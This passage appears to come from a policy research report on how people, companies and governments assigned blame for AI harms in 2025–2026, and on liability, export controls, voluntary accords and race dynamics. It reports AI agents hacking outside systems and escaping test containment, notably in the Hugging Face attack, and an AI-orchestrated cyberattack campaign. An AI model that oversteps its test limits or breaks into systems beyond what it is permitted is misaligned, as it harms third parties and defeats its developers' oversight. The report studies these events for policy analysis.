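When the developer was added, blame on the user who had only asked for money fell from 50 to 36, but blame on the AI did not change significantly. People can evidently blame a company without excusing its AI. The developer was at fault in both versions, so the experiment didn't test how people would judge a careful developer.

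In a real trial nobody can assign fault to an AI, because it is not a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied who gets that blame instead. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI in at least one case, most often in the manuscript and data cases, where the company had also contributed to the harm.

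The researchers then told the jurors that an AI cannot bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In the manuscript case, three jurors had each assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The company's share should rise to 55% if it answers for its AI, or to about 47% (40 ÷ 0.85) if everyone's share grows in proportion. One of the three instead cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%. Among all the judgments that had blamed the AI, 73% moved at least some of its share to the victim or the user, and 27% moved more to them than a proportional increase would.

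Making an AI seem human may also lead people to blame the company less. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, had 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. Some read that the AI was called Tony, liked playing the guitar and could make intentional decisions. This description raised the share of responsibility participants assigned to the AI from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's share from 29.5% to 23.2%.

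The evidence that the company benefited is weak. Joo used one-sided tests, which detect a change only in the predicted direction, and neither result would reach the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test. The shares of blame also had to add up to 100%, so any increase in the AI's share had to reduce someone else's. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party separately. Describing the AI as human-like again increased the blame on the AI, but the blame on the company did not fall.

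Nguyen and colleagues found almost no link between blaming an AI and seeing AI as human-like, with correlations of about 0.1. But they asked about the systems people use every day, whereas Joo varied how the story described the AI. The evidence for an effect of autonomy is better. It includes the bank experiment and a study cited in *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023), in which people gave an autonomous robot more blame or credit even when its autonomy had not directly affected the result.

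### How companies and officials assigned blame

Participants in these experiments read a settled account of what had happened. After a real incident, the parties compete to supply that account.

OpenAI answered the Raines' lawsuit in November 2025. It argued that the full chat history showed that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before using the product, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Its lawyers wrote that if anything had caused the death, it was at least partly Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT (quoted in Futurism).

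The fallback argument is that the user was to blame. It fits remedies such as stricter terms of use, age checks and the parental controls that OpenAI had introduced two months earlier. Lawyers often plead every defence available, so the wording is weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff believed. "Unforeseeable" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT had recommended help many times.

State attorneys general who wrote to AI companies that December blamed the developers instead. They recommended safety tests before release and asked companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety", according to California Insider's *Tech Companies Should Curb Sycophantic and Delusional AI Outputs, Attorneys General Say*.

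Anthropic called the GTG-1002 campaign "AI-orchestrated" in the title of its report but blamed a group that it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Blaming the attackers suggests responding with sanctions and better defences. The bank experiment suggests that most people would also blame them, because people chose GTG-1002's targets, much as Brown did when he ordered the hack. But participants also gave a score of 78 to a developer who had released the AI knowing that it could attack banks.

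The fifteen Republican attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack blamed the company. In their letter, which the Iowa Attorney General published, they said OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". They suggested the company might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which could lead to lawsuits. But they also asked OpenAI to stop advanced hacking tests, which put the burden on the company to prove it could run them safely, much as licensing would. Blaming a company can therefore lead to a demand to stop, although this demand covered only one kind of test.

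Senator Josh Hawley has argued for developer liability since before the attack. His office compared AI to a defective toy car, saying that parents can sue the maker if the car injures their child. At the September 2026 hearing, he complained that AI executives admit their product is out of control and then add, "But we're not responsible for it" (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). His bill would make reckless users liable as well as reckless developers, Roll Call reported. The bill, written with the Democrat Chris Murphy, covers civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

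People who see an agent as a product will usually want its maker to pay for the damage and build a safer one. Senator Josh Hawley's office said an earlier liability bill he proposed in 2025 aimed for accountability "without stifling innovation" (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). At the September hearing, Daniel Kokotajlo put more of the blame on the technology, warning that developers' ability to prevent misalignment was likely to decline as AI became more powerful. According to LaCasse, he suggested requiring companies to spend less of their resources on improving AI, which is much closer to a halt than liability is.

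### Whether people blame the wrong party

Supporters of a halt could argue that governments have not adopted one because people blame users, hackers and companies for harm that the technology caused. This argument holds only if people are wrong about the cause and would want a halt if they understood it correctly.

In many of these cases, people are right to blame a person or a company. People were behind the GTG-1002 and JadePuffer attacks, and OpenAI's careless testing let its agents reach Hugging Face. A court would have good reasons to hold OpenAI responsible, even if misalignment also contributed.

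The argument is stronger when blaming a company hides a fault in its models. For example, officials who blamed the Hugging Face attack entirely on a bad sandbox would choose too weak a remedy, because a better sandbox would not correct the agents' misalignment.

It is less clear that people who blame the AI would want a halt. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* claims that Claude "recklessly seeded a cyber-physical attack" during the Mexican breach, but recommends better ways to bring incidents to officials' attention. Dario Amodei wanted to slow down partly because of how the Hugging Face agents behaved, but still opposed a halt. So someone can blame the AI and reject a halt for other reasons.

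These experiments measured blame but not support for policies. Researchers could test whether one affects the other by describing the Hugging Face attack to half of a random sample as a company's negligence and to the other half as a model's misalignment, then asking everyone about liability, licensing and a halt. If the two halves gave similar answers, misattribution would explain very little. For now, misattribution is at best a partial explanation, and the Amodei example is a reason not to give it much weight.

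### Whether liability would slow development

Company liability could slow AI development without a halt. Suppose that a month of extra testing would cost a company *C* and reduce the probability of a disaster by Δ*p*. If the company would have to pay damages *D* after a disaster, the delay is worth it financially when

Δ*p* × *D* > *C*.

If testing cut the risk by one percentage point and the damages would be $20 billion, the company should accept a delay that costs up to $200 million. Without liability, its only financial reasons to wait would be other costs, such as damage to its reputation.

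Supporters and critics both expect liability to change what companies do. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports senators' argument that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, expects it to make developers design AI more responsibly from the outset (*New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable*). The libertarian magazine Reason, however, warned in *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) that two of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy.

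Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. This rule lets a victim collect full compensation from any defendant who is partly at fault. In their example, a victim loses $100,000, and a jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a rich defendant and 98% on a poorer one. If each defendant pays only its own share, the rich one owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, it may have to pay $99,000. The researchers accept that the rule could slow deployment, especially by smaller companies, but think the stronger incentive for safety is worth it.

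A company could fairly object to paying 99 times its share, and might fear that jurors would assign it a little undeserved fault to make it pay. The experiment found little evidence of this. After jurors learned one of four rules that made compensation depend on a fault threshold, only 10 of 258 judgments crossed that threshold. One juror cut a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the compensation, while giving almost the same explanation as before.

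Whether a developer is liable for harm done by AI would depend on the details of the law. Paul Ohm's proposal for strict liability covered serious physical injury or death connected to an AI cyberattack, according to LaCasse, so it would not have applied to the Hugging Face attack. Ohm also proposed letting people sue developers under the federal anti-hacking law, which could cover other losses. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

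Liability is weakest against the largest risks. A company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so a disaster that exceeds them adds nothing more to *D*. Human extinction would leave nobody to sue. A company that expects enormous profits from reaching superintelligence first might also accept the risk of lawsuits. These are good reasons to want licensing or a halt too, and lawmakers can adopt either alongside liability. A senior Senate Democrat unveiled a framework for "catastrophic" AI risks on the same day Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

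Europe may soon provide evidence of how much liability slows companies down. The European Union's strict liability rules cover AI products released from December 9, 2026. No US jurisdiction had adopted such a rule for AI products when Nguyen and colleagues wrote. If companies start releasing products later in Europe than in the United States, liability could be one reason, but so could the EU's other AI rules.

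## The public record: what governments had done by December 2026

Liability makes a company pay after a harm occurs. Governments can also restrict AI models directly, and by December 2026 a few had done so. The main questions about each measure are whether companies must obey it, whether it limits development or only release and reporting, and whether documents link it to an incident.

| Date | Measure | Binding? | What it affects | Documented link to an incident? |
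|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Reporting | No |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Reporting | No |
| June 2, 2026 | US executive order inviting companies to show the government new models early | No | Release | No, it followed a new capability |
| June 12–30 | US export controls on two Anthropic models | Yes | Release | No, officials cited security fears |
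| June 26–July 8 | US request that OpenAI limit access to GPT-5.6 | No | Release | No |
| July | Illinois's SB 315, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Reporting and audits | No |
| August 2 | EU powers to inspect models, restrict them and fine their makers | Yes | Release and reporting | No |
| August 24 | Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI | Yes | Disclosure of documents | Yes, the Hugging Face attack |
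| September | US–China dialogue on AI, with a channel for incidents | No | Neither | Unclear |
| September 29 | White House accord with six AI companies | No | Internal controls and audits | Indirect |
| October 14 | Iowa's legal claim over how OpenAI tests agents | Only if Iowa wins | Possibly testing | Yes, the Hugging Face attack |

None of these measures stops a company from training a more capable model. Iowa's claim comes closest to addressing development, because it challenges what OpenAI does inside the company. Alabama's subpoena for documents was the only act that was both binding and clearly a response to an incident. The chatbot laws had a much clearer link to deaths, but they don't cover frontier development.

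### Early access and the June export controls

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 told federal agencies to protect their systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as the latest in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity. The main provision for developers was a voluntary framework that officials had to design by August 1.

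Under the framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The developer may also give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. This period therefore comes before the first limited release, which may be well before the public release. The order rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

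The new executive order was a change of direction for Trump, who had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office. Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* attributes the new order to the hacking ability of new models, and names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also says Mythos triggered the order.

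Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most powerful models. Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic probably shut out Americans too because it had no quick way to check users' nationality. The law firm advises other developers to consider whether they need to make such checks.

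The department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", where a company shares controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls and announced that "a license is no longer required" to export or share the two models (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The United States had required a licence for the two models for 18 days, but only to export them.

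Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic restored access on July 1. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called this a "fragile truce".

OpenAI accepted a similar restriction without an order. On June 26 it announced that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would get GPT-5.6 at first. It said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news". On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

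Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing in early November to provide information about it. Some of the tests have good reason to stay secret, since publishing a hacking test could help attackers or let companies train for it. But Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* points out that officials could classify the tests and still publish a threshold of computing power or capability, so developers would know which models the government wants to review.

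### The White House accord

On September 29, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with Trump. It is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because the administration now calls all AI "super intelligence."

The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give staff enough authority to keep the models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to independent audits and a board-level committee to review their progress. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing"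 and announced no means of enforcement.

The accord is the best evidence that the Hugging Face attack led to federal action. Duball writes that the attack set off the latest push for safety, and the promises address the failures of monitoring and communication behind the attack. A safety team with real authority might have prevented it. But Duball also mentions the developers' calls for a slower pace, and Coxon's post had alarmed Congress earlier that month, so the attack was probably not the only cause.

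The September text set no dates, but the companies agreed to some on December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December 31 deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit takes years.

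Supporters see self-regulation as a reasonable start. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework a positive step in many ways, though it leaves questions open. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagreed, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

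Pascal's objection seems right about the most dangerous case, when a rival is about to overtake a company. The company is most likely to break its promises then, and the accord gives the government no way to enforce them. The accord does give officials and journalists a list of promises to check, which they did not have in July.

### Bills before Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December. Trump still opposed federal legislation at the time of the accord, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of an earlier House task force. Members of both parties nevertheless had bills or promised them:

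- *AI Kill Switch Act*: Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's bill was before Congress by the time of Coxon's post, but had not passed.
- *The Sanders–Casar pause*: the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised in September is the only proposal here that would be a halt, and it has not become law.
- *Hawley's liability bill*: Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill on hacking by agents has not passed either.
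- *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*: this has the broadest approach to frontier developers, with transparency rules, independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press. It remains a proposal.

A narrower bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. Such notice would have been useful in the summer of 2026, when members of Congress had to write to OpenAI for details.

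The Hugging Face attack clearly influenced some of this activity. Hawley's bill deals with the kind of failure that occurred, and he announced his plans at a hearing about the attack. The Sanders–Casar promise came in the week of Coxon's post. But legislators can make new proposals with very little effort. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then.

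### State laws and lawsuits

States have imposed more requirements on frontier developers than Congress has. California's SB 53 requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A company would probably worry more about the publicity from a violation than about the fine.

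Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits will start in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). They will be mandatory, unlike the audits in the White House accord, but will start about a year later.

The 2026 incidents probably didn't lead to any of these laws. California and New York adopted theirs in 2025. The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack, but the legislature had almost certainly passed it before the attack, since it normally finishes its main session in May.

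Federal policy has partly worked against state regulation. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from around the time of the June order that would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden some state AI laws. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. That law does not concern frontier risks, but a successful challenge could discourage other states from regulating AI.

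Courts may reach a binding decision about the Hugging Face attack before any legislature does. Besides Iowa's claim, OpenAI faces a class action under California's computer-fraud law. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously. If a court agreed, developers would have a strong reason to contain their tests, but the ruling wouldn't restrict what they could train.

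### Europe, Australia and China

The European Union has the strongest permanent powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For all the leading developers, the 3% limit applies because their turnover exceeds €500 million.

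The EU had set the August date in its 2024 AI Act, so no incident prompted these powers, though one may prompt their first major use. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, because agents from both companies had hacked outside systems during tests. A penalty would be a binding response to an agent escape, and the EU would not need a new law to impose it. The 2024 proposal for licensing rules that take effect automatically also relies on having the law in place before an incident.

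The Commission may not get that far. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). OpenAI never intended to sell the research model that did most of the hacking, which strengthens its claim to the exemption. But the agents broke into a real company's servers, and it would be odd for a research exemption to cover that.

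Australia's government began to plan tougher AI rules after the Medicare breach, according to Information Age, but a plan does not yet bind anyone.

By December 2026, the United States and China had only talked about AI. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but Thorbecke notes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that he gave no details. China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control".

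The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement after the talks included this, according to Voice of America. An incident channel could still be useful, because each government might otherwise mistake an escaped AI agent for an attack by the other. But an international halt would need shared limits and a way to verify compliance, and the two countries have announced neither.

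### Whether the United States already has licensing

Congress has enacted nothing binding on frontier AI, and no country has halted its development. Many supporters of a halt would therefore call this record a failure. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, describes it very differently, arguing that the United States already has a licensing system in practice. He made the case again in Lawfare in October.

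Conner's argument depends on the order of events. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to limit a release, and OpenAI agreed, having just seen what could happen to a company that displeased the government. The administration then decided when OpenAI could release the model to everyone. Conner accepts that no single step is a licensing system, but thinks that together they "amount to one". On this view, the framework is voluntary only in name, because every request carries the threat of export controls.

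People with very different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) is particularly good evidence because its author called the executive order a hidden preapproval system when Trump signed it, before either company had to hold back a model. Lee had wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic, but in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) took the restriction on GPT-5.6 as a sign that it was not.

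Just Security objects that the administration could not lawfully create mandatory licensing under the order, because the order invokes no statute that would allow it, and expects that courts would quickly stop an attempt. This is a good argument about the order, but it doesn't refute Conner, whose system works only because companies prefer not to fight the government. A developer that sued might win after several months but lose far more in sales than it would have by waiting two weeks.

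A better reason to doubt that this is licensing is that licensing follows a rule, and nobody outside the process knows what the rule is here. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) himself says the public does not know which models the framework covers. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the "worst version" of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact.

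The legal threat is also limited, because export controls restrict only foreigners' access. Americans lost access to the models after the June order only because Anthropic switched them off for everyone. A company that could reliably check nationality might obey a similar order and keep selling to Americans, though losing its foreign customers would be a serious penalty.

In November, Dario Amodei asked for a law that would let the government block releases. This is some evidence on the same side, because it suggests that he did not consider the existing power adequate. It also fits Anthropic's position in June, when, according to Transformer, the company argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but not in this way.

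How the system worked after July is largely unknown. Companies released more capable models in the autumn, but the framework is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the government reviewed them closely, approved them with little scrutiny or never asked to see them. The public evidence for de facto licensing still comes mostly from two companies in one month.

The federal government did take binding action, but on this evidence "licensing" is too strong a word for it. The administration showed that it could get a frontier model off the market almost immediately, which many people had thought politically impossible under this president. It has used that power only on releases, without published criteria, and could stop at any time.

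Supporters of licensing have reasons to dislike this arrangement. Conner worries that a president could approve an ally's model and hold back a rival's, or give one political party early access before an election. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. RANE, a risk-analysis company, worries instead that limits on releases will slow American companies and help Chinese ones sell competing models.

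### Capability came before harm

The federal government took its strongest action in June, when it restricted models from two companies because of their capabilities. None of those models had a publicly known victim comparable to Hugging Face or the Mexican government. By contrast, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked a real company, the federal response was a voluntary accord.

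Another possible explanation for the June controls is the Defense Department's legal and political fight with Anthropic, which began in February. The department was trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Conner thinks that another administration might have restricted the models too, but that this history leaves little reason to trust the government's motives. The fight may explain why Anthropic got a formal order while OpenAI got a request, but not why OpenAI got a request at all, so fear of what the models could do probably played a part.

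The attack did not noticeably speed up work on the framework, which officials finished in early August, about when the order required. They may have changed the text in response during the two weeks after OpenAI's admission, but outsiders can't check while the text stays secret.

A review of releases would in any case have been a poor defence against this attack. The administration approved the broad release of GPT-5.6 on July 8, and two days later agents began breaking into Hugging Face. A research model not meant for release carried out most of the break-in, so OpenAI had no reason to submit it under a framework for early access to new products.

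## Theory and models: why responses stopped short of a halt or licensing

Several explanations for the limited response to the 2026 incidents could be true at once, so it helps to ask what each one predicts that the others don't.

### Who set the agenda

Perhaps the people who decide what Congress votes on didn't want a vote. If so, we would expect bills to stall even when members of both parties support them, and to start moving once someone else controls the schedule.

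Events in September 2026 fit the first half of this prediction. Solender reported that, with four House working days left before the election, Speaker Mike Johnson planned to bring up a narrow bill on data centres but nothing broader on AI. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes Johnson as accepting "some guardrails" while proposing "one big meeting" with industry leaders and telling people not to panic. On the same day, President Trump blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". A day later he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to eNCA.

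The short calendar explains less than it seems to, because Congress passed nothing after the election either. Trump was not against all intervention, since his administration restricted models in June. And governments in Beijing, London and Brussels, where Republican leaders have no say, didn't adopt a halt either.

### Voters, companies and markets

If low salience held Congress back, we would expect legislators to prefer AI issues that touch something voters already care about. There is some sign of this. Two days after the election, Senator Chuck Schumer, the likely majority leader, named energy costs from data centres as one of his priorities, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a reprinted Reuters story. But low salience matters less for the executive branch, which could act without a new law.

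The lobbying explanation predicts that companies will oppose restrictions and that the legislators they support will block them. Industry-backed groups spent heavily against state AI rules. But in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, publicly supported a slower pace, and Republican leaders ignored them, which would be surprising if AI companies controlled Congress. Representative Greg Landsman, a Democrat, told Solender that "Everyone, including the industry, wants to be regulated".

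One reply is that a company risks nothing by supporting a slowdown until somebody writes a bill. The industry is also divided. At OpenAI, the president helped to fund the largest anti-regulation network, while the chief executive endorsed a slower pace. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the companies may want a slowdown because they are spending investors' money so quickly, and ask why Congress doesn't just use existing laws. If they are right about the motive, the September statements are weak evidence of how the companies would treat binding rules. But lobbying would then poorly explain the lack of a slowdown, since the companies stood to gain from one. Lobbying records and successive drafts of a bill would be better evidence than public statements.

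Politicians may also avoid a halt because they fear that it would damage the economy and that voters would blame them for a market crash. Claims Journal reports that technology shares fell sharply on the Thursday after the election, partly because investors worried that the new Congress would slow AI development. The next day Trump promised to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI.

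However, share prices also fell because investors doubted that the industry's huge investments would pay off. The fall is also evidence both for and against the economic explanation, since investors who sold because they feared legislation evidently didn't think the economic stake made it impossible. And the economic stake explains the lack of a halt much better than the lack of mandatory testing, which would cost the companies far less.

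### No agreed policy

Another possibility is that many members of Congress wanted to do something but had nothing ready to pass. If so, we would expect governments to act faster where they already have a usable law or draft than where they have to start from scratch.

Democrats were divided well before the attack. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that in June some wanted a compromise with Republicans, others wanted sweeping rules, and a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft. In September, Solender described Congress as being at the "concepts of a plan" stage. eNCA adds that AI touches national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, so responsibility is split among committees that rarely act together.

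A select committee could bring the work together, and most of Solender's sources thought the idea had wide support. Some members privately disliked it because their own committees might lose work. More than two months after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a committee of both chambers to deal with the automation of AI research. Either committee could write a policy, but Congress would still have to pass it.

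This explanation fits the wider record best. The Commerce Department already had export controls when it wanted to restrict Anthropic's models, and advocates for children already had draft remedies when the chatbot deaths occurred, but nobody had an equally finished plan for a halt. However, people put more work into a bill when they think it has a chance, so the lack of a finished plan may be partly a result of leaders who would never have allowed a vote on it.

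### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon combined several of these explanations in a theory he published in 1984. He argued that major policy change requires three separate "streams" to come together. In the problem stream, people pay serious attention to a problem. In the policy stream, specialists develop a workable solution. In the politics stream, those in power have the motive and opportunity to adopt it. When all three meet, a brief "window of opportunity" opens.

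Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that the streams run at different speeds. Attention can shift to a new problem in days, while a good solution may take years to develop. Advocates therefore prepare solutions in advance and wait for a suitable problem, but most policy windows close before anyone has used them.

In September 2026 the problem stream was strong. Coxon's post and Dario Amodei's essay came soon after the detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack. Kingdon thought an event holds attention best when it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds", and many Americans were already worried about AI. The policy stream was only partly ready. The kill-switch bill had been drafted, but the Senate's testing bill and Bernie Sanders's proposed pause had no public text yet. The politics stream was mostly unfavorable to action because Trump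 and Johnson saw no emergency.

Kingdon's account also helps to explain why the proposals that advanced were so mild. Supporters of an idea change it until enough people can accept it, a process he called "softening". To survive, an idea has to look technically feasible, fit the values of the specialists who discuss it, have a tolerable cost, and be acceptable to the public and to elected officials. A halt does badly on most of these criteria. Nobody has shown that governments could verify an international halt, AI researchers disagree about whether one is desirable, and more Americans favor a slowdown than a halt. Testing and reporting rules do much better. So even if all three streams had met in September, Congress would probably have adopted something closer to the Senate's testing bill than to Sanders's pause.

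The theory is almost too easy to apply, because after any failure someone can say that the streams didn't meet. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, found 3,459 articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited it, but only 334 stated in their abstracts that they applied or tested it. Critics complain that researchers use Kingdon's vocabulary without sharing his definitions. Testing the theory here requires naming the blocked stream in advance and seeing what happens when it opens. Kingdon observed that often only a change of government, or of the balance of power in Congress, gives policymakers the motive to act. The balance of power in Congress changed in November.

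### Rivalry with China and the logic of a race

Johnson warned that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins". If rivalry with China is the main obstacle, we would expect American leaders to resist rules that slow only American companies and to be more open to limits that also bind China.

A game-theory paper that first appeared in December 2025 goes further. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race can continue even if both sides fully understand the danger. Two countries are close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Each can deploy it first or wait and let the other do so. Their payoffs are:

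Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Here *V* is the value of safe AGI, π is the probability that the AGI is safe, and *S* is the share of the value that goes to the country that waited. *D* is the damage each country suffers if the AGI is unsafe, and *I* is the leader's cost of deployment. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, so *S* is close to zero.

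The expected damage, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs. A country that waits suffers the disaster too, because its rival's AGI causes it. When a country compares leading with following, the damage cancels out, and it prefers to deploy whenever

*V* > *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)π].

*D* does not appear in this condition. Suppose *V* is 20, *I* is 10, *S* is zero, and a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. A warning shot then convinces everyone that a disaster would do twice as much damage as they had thought.

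| Rival's chance of safe AGI | Damage (*D*) | Payoff from deploying first | Payoff from waiting | Advantage of deploying first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | −4 | −10 | 6 |
| 80% | 100 | −14 | −20 | 6 |
| 70% | 50 | −4 | −15 | 11 |
| 70% | 100 | −14 | −30 | 16 |

In every row, the country expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more by waiting. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". With equal safety, the region runs from 12.5 to 25 before the warning shot and from 12.5 to 37.5 afterwards, so greater danger widens it.

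The last two rows show how a warning shot can speed up the race. A country that thinks its rival is more careless has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". This premium equals *D* multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety, so it doubles when *D* doubles. Trump reasoned similarly in September when he suggested that winning the race would help deal with AI's risks.

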